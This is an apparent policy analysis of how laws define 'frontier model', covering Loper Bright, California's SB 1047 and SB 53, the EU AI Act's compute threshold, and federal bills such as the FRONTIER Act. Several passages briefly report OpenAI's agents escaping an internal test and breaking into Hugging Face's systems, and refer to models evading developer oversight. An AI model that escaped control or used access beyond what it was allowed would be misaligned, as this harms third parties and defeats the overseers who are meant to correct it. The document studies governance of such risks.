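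The department won in 2011 because of Chevron deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous federal statute. The court found that the statute was ambiguous about motors of 1 to 3 horsepower and that the department's reading was reasonable. It therefore didn't have to decide whether that reading was the best one.

The Supreme Court abolished Chevron deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. If the manufacturers sued today, the department could still argue that Congress had implicitly let it define the term. If that argument failed, the judge would choose whichever of the two definitions fitted the statute better. The department's view would count only as far as the judge found it persuasive.

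The same dispute could arise over AI. Suppose Congress required safety tests for "frontier models", defined them as the most advanced foundation models, and didn't say who should work out the details. If an agency set the threshold at 10^25 operations, a company with a model just above it could sue, arguing that its model is too far behind the leaders to be at the frontier. A judge with no technical training would have to decide who was right.

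Congress can avoid most of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her *Loper Bright* dissent that courts would now play a commanding role in questions such as how to regulate AI. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* considers this somewhat exaggerated, because Congress can still give agencies such express instructions. But Congress also has to foresee what the agency will need to change, which is harder. Permission to adjust a compute threshold might not include permission to replace it with a capability test.

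Even broad permission may not be enough, because of the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. The paper imagines a law that requires licences for frontier models and lets an agency set the "technical conditions" that define them. The agency uses a compute threshold for ten years, then adds a capability test to cover a newly invented kind of AI that needs little training compute. A sceptical court might decide that Congress had never clearly approved such a large extension of the licensing system, even though the statute told the agency to update the definition.

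A related doctrine, nondelegation, stops Congress from handing over its power to make laws. Congress currently only has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. That standard is easy to meet, but the Supreme Court may tighten it. These limits all apply to federal agencies, and a state agency interpreting a state statute would face that state's own rules.

### Supercomputers and the wrong kind of update

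The United States has already tried to regulate computing with a performance threshold. In the 1990s and early 2000s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). The threshold was meant to control a small number of exceptional machines.

Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to count as supercomputers. The controls then threatened to stop American companies from exporting them, so the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to protect the industry. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the MTOPS measure eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".

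Raising the threshold could fix the first problem but not the second, because no threshold will work if the measure no longer reflects what officials care about. For instance, the theoretical speed of one machine means little if a buyer can link many cheaper machines to do the same work.

Compute thresholds for AI could fail in both ways, so it matters whether whoever updates them can change only the number or also what it measures.

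### SB 1047's two attempts

The definition in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed later that year, did not need updating, because it included a performance test. The test covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

The model required for comparison probably did not exist in 2024, because the most capable models at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. A developer in 2028 would have had to estimate how well this hypothetical model would have done on benchmarks that people might no longer use.

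The final version, which had the $100 million cost floor instead of this test, left updates to a state agency, the Government Operations Agency. The 10^26 threshold would have applied until the start of 2027, when the agency was to replace it with its own figure. If the agency missed that date, the original threshold would have stayed in force until the agency acted. According to a digest of the bill on the legislative database LegiPlex, the agency would have issued new regulations every year, and the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models within the agency.

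Under the final bill's text, the agency could have changed the compute figures but nothing else. It could not have added a capability test, and only the legislature could have changed the cost floor. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), a set of comments to experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, incorrectly describes the bill as having no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation.

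The cost floor would also have limited how far the agency could lower the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, with chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost about $69 million and the model would fall outside the law. Whatever threshold the agency then set, a training run below about 1.4 × 10^26 operations would have cost too little to be covered. The final bill therefore allowed for the category growing too large, but not for dangerous models becoming cheap to train.

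### California's annual review

SB 53, a 2025 California law, gives the executive branch even less power over the definition. An earlier draft let the Attorney General use regulations to adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the legislature.

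Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", the tendency of a fixed threshold to cover more developers over time. The statute supports this reading, because it requires the department to consider how to make "frontier model" apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and "large frontier developer" apply to well-resourced companies. The legislature therefore seems to have expected the frontier to move, even though it set a fixed threshold.

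The California Department of Technology has to take five things into account:

- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, adopting a definition from federal law or regulation where that fits the purposes of SB 53;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or deploying a model that the law will cover them;
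- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can check the answer.

Compute does well on the third and fourth considerations but badly on the fifth, since companies rarely publish their figures. The list omits how closely a measure tracks danger and how easily a company can evade it, so it favours a definition that is easy to apply over one that is hard to evade. Arnold and Bernardo had asked the expert group to add both. The department can still raise them, because its recommendations also have to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

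The department stopped accepting comments on 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing in August, and the report does not appear to have come out since. It is too early to say whether the department will propose a higher figure, a different test or no change.

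The recommendations will have no legal force unless the legislature passes a bill adopting them and the governor signs it. A California bill passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the report and more than two years after Newsom signed the original law.

This review is separate from the recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November 2026, which a different panel of four experts wrote. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes that panel's proposals for emergency shutdowns, independent auditors and faster incident reports. Neither that article nor Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions any change to the definition of a frontier model.

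The governor's order that set up the panel did ask for a change to another definition in the same law. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently without injuring anyone. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that Newsom wanted the definition to include such incidents. The definition had needed revision within a year of becoming law, for a reason unrelated to any number in it.

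### The European Commission's unused power

The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law. *Article 51*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission amend them by "delegated act", a measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could respond if compute stopped being a good measure. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

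The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update the thresholds when necessary. But the Act sets no date for a review, and the Commission largely decides when a change is necessary. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision.

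An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. If it keeps to that order, it will review the threshold's level before it considers whether compute is still the right measure.

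By April, the Commission still had not committed to a new figure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the existing threshold within months, and that experts and governments had urged an update. The threshold does not seem to have changed since: the AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, when a package of amendments took effect, still sets it at 10^25, and no later delegated act on it appears to exist. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

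The delay does less harm than it would in California, because a European provider can contest its classification and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Still, the European experience suggests that giving an official the power to update a definition does not ensure that it gets updated.

### A standing order to update

Maldonado wants Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, responsible for the definition. In consultation with industry, the centre would write a "dynamic" definition based on dangerous capabilities and set up a process for updating it regularly. Maldonado argues that without a federal definition, the state and European ones will diverge further.

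This is still a proposal, and the draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses California's fixed figure. Maldonado also leaves open how the centre's definition would become binding, which matters because the centre belongs to a standards agency, not a regulator. If another agency had to adopt each new version as a regulation, every update might take a year or more. Congress could instead write a statute that refers to the centre's current definition, as it did with the reference work on medicines. That would be much faster, but it would give the centre great power over an important industry, and a company that objected would probably challenge it in court.

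| Design | Who updates the definition | What they can change | Timetable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Nobody, because the performance test adjusts itself | Nothing | None | Dropped from the bill |
| SB 1047, final version | Government Operations Agency | Compute figures only | By 1 January 2027, then every year | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Anything | Advice due every year from 1 January 2027 | First report apparently not yet published |
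| EU AI Act | European Commission | Thresholds, benchmarks and indicators | None | Threshold still 10^25 |
| Maldonado's proposal | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The whole definition | Regular, with no interval given | Not in any law |

### Giving developers enough warning

If officials can change a definition quickly, it could change while a developer is training a model. Developers can estimate their compute in advance, but they can only use that estimate to predict whether a law will cover them if the threshold stays the same.

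If an agency raises a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, a company with a half-trained model of 5 × 10^25 operations is released from some duties. If the agency lowers it from 10^26 to 10^25, the same company acquires duties it had no chance to plan for. An agency could therefore let increases take effect at once and apply reductions only to training runs that start after, say, six months' notice. A dangerous model might escape the duties in the meantime, but for months rather than the years a new statute could take.

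Arnold and Bernardo suggest holding reviews at fixed intervals, with set procedures and advance notice, so that companies at least know when a change might come. They also suggest that legislators state the purpose of updates in the law. For example, a law might allow an agency to extend it only to the most advanced models in some field or to models that substantially increase a particular risk. This would reassure companies that a law about catastrophes won't end up covering ordinary chatbots. It might also help in court, because a judge could see what Congress had authorised. They add that the agency needs enough staff and data, and should be able to act between reviews in an emergency.

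A legislature can also keep the threshold and exempt individual models. Under one suggestion, a model could become exempt if it had been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question. This helps when a threshold has become too low, since nobody has to agree on a new number, but it doesn't extend the rules to dangerous models that were never covered.

A company can plan around a compute threshold that changes every January, but it would find yearly changes to the capability tests Maldonado has in mind much harder to plan for. Officials could change the classified benchmark in the June 2026 order without most developers finding out.

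The most workable arrangement is probably a compute threshold that an agency resets on a known date, together with a power to designate individual models that turn out to be dangerous. Most developers would then know whether the definition covered them before they reserved any chips. The few whose models the agency designated later could fairly complain that they had no warning, but test results showing that a model is dangerous are a better reason to cover it without warning than a change in the threshold.

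## What depends on being inside the boundary

Once a model counts as a frontier model, its developer has to publish documents and report accidents that other AI companies may keep private. The American duties are fairly light so far, so a mistake in the definition does little damage. A mistake would do much more damage under several bills in Congress that would also let the government stop a company from releasing a covered model, or even from using it in-house.

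### Duties in four jurisdictions

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends compulsory transparency as the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The table compares what the three states require of large frontier developers with what the EU requires of companies whose models have systemic risk.

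| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Must publish one | Must publish one | Must publish one | Must assess and reduce systemic risks, but the Act doesn't require a published framework |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
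| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Probably 1 January 2027, the state's default date | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

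A smaller frontier developer doesn't need a framework in any of the three states, but it still has to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois require large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them, and that California and Illinois require developers to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

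A company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. But California can also fine a large developer for failing to follow the framework it has published, which makes the company's promises legally binding. The law leaves companies some room to respond by promising less.

### Five models and five tests

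Five imaginary models show how much the tests' results differ. In this simplified comparison, careful testing has shown that each model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, though the biology model could help only an expert.

- **The big company's model** is closed, took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and leads the rankings. Its developer earns $20 billion a year.
- **The start-up's model** is identical, but its developer earns $15 million a year and spends $1.4 billion on research.
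- **The open model** took 5 × 10^25 operations and is four months behind the leader. Its developer earns $100 million a year, spends $400 million on research and publishes the weights.
- **The distilled model** is a small general model that a tiny firm trained on a leading model's answers, using 6 × 10^23 operations. It is 20 points behind the leader on Epoch's capability index.
- **The biology model** took 10^24 operations. A university laboratory trained it on DNA and protein sequences, and it can't hold a conversation.

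| Model | Relative test | Danger test | EU systemic-risk category | California | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big company's | In | In | In | In, upper tier | In |
| Start-up's | In | In | In | In, lower tier | Out by revenue, in by research spending |
| Open | In with a 15-point margin, probably out with a 5-point one | In | In | Out | Out |
| Distilled | Out | In | Out, unless the Commission designates it | Out | Out |
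| Biology | Out | In, unless the definition requires a general model | Out | Out | Out |

The tests agree only about the big company's model, which everyone would have called a frontier model anyway.

The start-up's model and the big company's are the same, so no test of the model itself can separate them. The disagreement is about what a small company can afford. California does not require the start-up to write a framework, and SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the state has little means of enforcing the start-up's remaining duties. That leniency makes sense for a company with a dozen employees but is harder to defend for one that spends $1.4 billion a year on research.

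Whether the open model passes the relative test depends on the margin, as it does for most leading open models. In Europe, its compute is five times the threshold. The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their models have systemic risk. In California, its compute is half the threshold, and no official can add it to the category. The developer of a closed model of the same ability might have had to publish a framework there when that model led the field four months earlier. California requires nothing for the open model, even though nobody can withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

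A relative test doesn't cover the distilled model because general benchmarks measure average ability, and the model is dangerous in only one field. It falls below the compute thresholds because its teacher's training doesn't count toward them. Even the European Commission might not be able to designate it, since designation depends on capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and this model is well behind them in most respects. The Commission would have to argue that ability in one field is enough. Otherwise the developer would have only the lighter European duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

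The biology model can't take most of the tests in a general ranking, and the European and Californian rules both exclude it because it isn't general enough. The American order of October 2023 would have covered it, because its training used 10^24 operations, ten times the order's separate threshold for biological models. Since the order was revoked, no general American rule on frontier models has replaced that threshold.

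### Two kinds of mistake

A definition can cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones. The sponsors of federal legislation tend to talk about the burden on small companies. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the FRONTIER Act, discussed below, one supporter praises the bill for tying coverage to research spending, so that smaller innovators can build "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape". People who worry about catastrophes point out that missing a dangerous model could lead to deaths, which is much worse than wasting some staff time on an unnecessary report.

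Both are right about some duties. Suppose that a duty costs a developer *c*, that its model has a probability *p* of causing a disaster costing *H*, and that the duty would prevent a fraction *r* of such disasters. Covering the model is then worthwhile if:

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose a disaster would cost $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk, and a duty would prevent half of such disasters. If the duty costs $1 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent. If it delays a release and costs $50 million, the chance has to be above 10 per cent. So a category can reasonably be wider when the duty is to file a report than when it is to wait for permission.

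Nobody knows *p* to within a factor of ten, and the two sides also make different assumptions about the other quantities. Opponents of wide coverage often doubt that paperwork prevents much, so they assume a small *r*. Supporters are thinking of disasters that would cost far more than $1 billion, some of them irreversible.

Evidence about the cost of regulation is also poor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, 131 of which passed in 2025, so it gives little idea of what a law covering five or ten developers would cost.

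A duty to disclose can also produce useful evidence, a benefit the formula leaves out. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors describe a dilemma: lawmakers can entrench bad policy by acting early or leave people unprotected by acting late. They see California's law as a way to generate the evidence that later laws will need. Even if a covered model turns out to be harmless, its test results are useful for deciding where the boundary should be.

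### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies to a model only once it is released doesn't cover anything the company does with it beforehand. *AI Legislative Status*, by the law firm Buchanan, recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test in July 2026 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's platform. The reports that accompany each new model would not have helped, because they are due only when the developer deploys the model.

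The state laws cover internal use mainly by requiring a safety framework. A large developer in California must describe how it manages catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. New York and Illinois have similar rules on frameworks. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so a start-up that never released its model would have few obligations in any of these states unless something went wrong.

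Even then, it might not have to report a loss of control under California's law, which requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. The federal proposals by Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drop that condition.

European law depends more on whether a model is released. The AI Act imposes duties on companies that place a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A company that plans to sell its model in Europe has to start assessing the risks during training, but a company that kept its best model for its own researchers could argue that the rules don't apply to that model.

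On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or deploys it internally. The outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report.

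It isn't obvious when internal use begins. Developers run a model constantly while they train it, so requiring an assessment before every run would be unworkable. California's law refers to the decision to use a model "extensively" in-house, which is sensible for everyday work but may not cover a single test. A duty to test a model before using it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which began during a test, so a law would also have to cover the security of the test.

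### Which developers the federal bills would cover

Obernolte and Trahan have worked on two bills that both define a frontier model by California's threshold of 10^26 operations but treat small companies differently. Their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, whereas none of the state laws sets a minimum revenue for the lower tier. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a developer with revenue above $500 million would also have to publish a framework covering internal and external deployment. It would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to audit it. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the audits would happen every six months.

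The federal draft would not cover the imaginary start-up, with its $15 million in revenue. The draft would also suspend for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, so the start-up would probably lose its Californian duties, with nothing to replace them. A lab that had raised billions but sold nothing could build the most capable model in the world under fewer rules than it faces now.

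The pair's next bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, fixes most of this. It has three tiers, and its revenue and spending figures include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
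| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework; register; have an annual compliance audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The start-up is now a frontier developer again. It would not be a large one, however much it spent, because three years of revenue at $15 million a year comes to $45 million. Revenue from one more good customer could make it a large frontier developer.

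An under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the official include the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out the others. Better training methods might let a developer produce a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Including that developer would then require a lower threshold, which the official could not set.

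The threshold also limits what states could do. In its July form, the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. That might have blocked a state from requiring incident reports about distilled models, depending on how broadly a court read the clause. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would let stronger state laws stand. A state could then cover a dangerous model that the federal definition missed. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December.

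Two newer proposals appear in Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. The main differences are in what the government could do to a covered model:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Who checks the models or developers | Effect on state laws |
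|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | No emergency power, though attorneys general could seek injunctions over violations | Licensed private organisations | Suspends laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Private auditors and licensed organisations | Bars new obligations in three areas |
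| FRONTIER Act, revised | The government, for dangerous models | Licensed private organisations | Lets stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the companies | Lets stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act | The government, because each release needs its approval | Private organisations | Lets stronger laws survive |
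| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Registered private evaluators | Overrides some laws |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. Government testers would examine models before both internal and external deployment, and officials could limit how fast a company's models improve or require a certain amount of human oversight. In effect, the government could forbid fully automated AI research. But apart from the emergency powers, most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. A new model takes the lead about every seven weeks, so roughly eleven could do so in that time.

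Anthropic's draft would let the government act in fewer cases. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a judge could suspend a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm as great as in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts points out that no incident the leading labs had disclosed had caused that much harm. Officials would therefore have to persuade a judge by predicting harm greater than any in those incidents.

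Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) was much harsher in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writing that the draft would arguably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Amodei's outline of 30 November moved somewhat closer to the critics' position and would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

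None of these proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed by then. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but that it is still unclear what the new Congress will do about AI.

### When the government can block a release

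US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, even without a statutory definition of a frontier model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, customers could not use them again until 1 July.

Losing its best products for nearly three weeks penalizes a company more heavily than any fine in SB 53. Its customers had no warning of the interruption.

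The July version of the FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of action. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be extended only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A company that defied it could owe $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

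The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Being inside the boundary would therefore protect a company as well as burden it. Anthropic's draft would protect companies more, because it would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model at all. It is unclear how much the FRONTIER Act would have helped Anthropic in June, because the government could have given a reason other than catastrophic risk, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

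Mistakes in the definition have different consequences for an emergency power than for a licence. Including a harmless model in an emergency power does little harm, since officials must still show that the particular model is dangerous before they can stop it. But if the definition misses a dangerous model, officials can't use the power at all. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders apply only above 10^26 operations, so the Commerce Secretary could not use them against the distilled model in the example, even with proof that it was helping someone build a weapon. There is a good case for giving an emergency power a wider scope than the reporting duties, but the bill gives both the same scope.

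Under a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's, every model covered by the definition has to wait for approval, including harmless ones. This makes a narrow definition more attractive. A precise definition is also more attractive, because developers need to know before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model whether they will need permission to release it.

Some proposals would attach even heavier consequences to vaguer terms. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes part of their definition, which covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". Current models already exceed most people at some tasks and fail at others that are easy for a child. The ban might therefore cover products on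 sale today if matching people at one task were enough, or cover nothing until it was too late if a system had to match them at everything. The definition also includes systems able to dominate humans, which a developer could hardly test for safely.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies to obtain a charter, much as banks do. Congress would have to approve those worth $1 billion or more. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company". A bank that builds its own fraud detector might count as one, which would matter because a chartered AI company could not own a bank.

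### Criticism of the category

In *The harms of terminology* (2024), Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it has colonial associations and draws attention away from harm AI is already doing and toward speculative future dangers. On this view, a better threshold wouldn't help. A hiring program that unfairly rejects applicants is not a frontier model under any of the definitions, however many people it affects.

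The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, made a related criticism in September 2026. It warned that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harm to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The group also worries about capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation, and about "regulatory moats" that keep competitors out.

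Leading companies have been involved in writing these rules. Lab employees helped write the paper that made "frontier AI" a policy term. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported in 2025. Anthropic later wrote a bill of its own, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. A company may sincerely want rules that also suit it, and legislators need technical advice from somewhere, so the companies' support doesn't prove that a law is bad.

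The moat argument is fairly weak against laws like California's, which give small developers fewer duties than large ones. It is stronger against a licensing system, because a start-up with one model loses more from a three-month wait than a company with ten. It is also stronger against secret tests whose rules only the large companies have seen. The complaint about Anthropic's draft bill is almost the opposite, that it would be too easy on Anthropic, so leading companies could benefit from either strict or lenient rules.

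Defenders of the category reply that other laws govern how people use AI. The FRONTIER Act's July text would keep those laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists clauses that preserve generally applicable law, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, and protections for minors. If a hiring program rejected an applicant because of race, the applicant could still sue under discrimination law, regardless of how much compute was used to train the program.

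It is also hard to show that attention to the frontier has crowded out other AI concerns. According to Buchanan, the only AI bill the current Congress had passed by the summer of 2026 was one against sharing deepfakes and "revenge porn", which is a present harm. Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the technology industry's objections.

But the reply depends on the other laws being adequate, and some have become weaker. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law that mainly requires notices. EPIC, a privacy group, said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements. The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI while leaving its duties for general-purpose models in force. A person turned down for a loan by a small, ordinary model may therefore have less protection than critics of the frontier category would like, and no change to the definition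 of a frontier model would give that person more.
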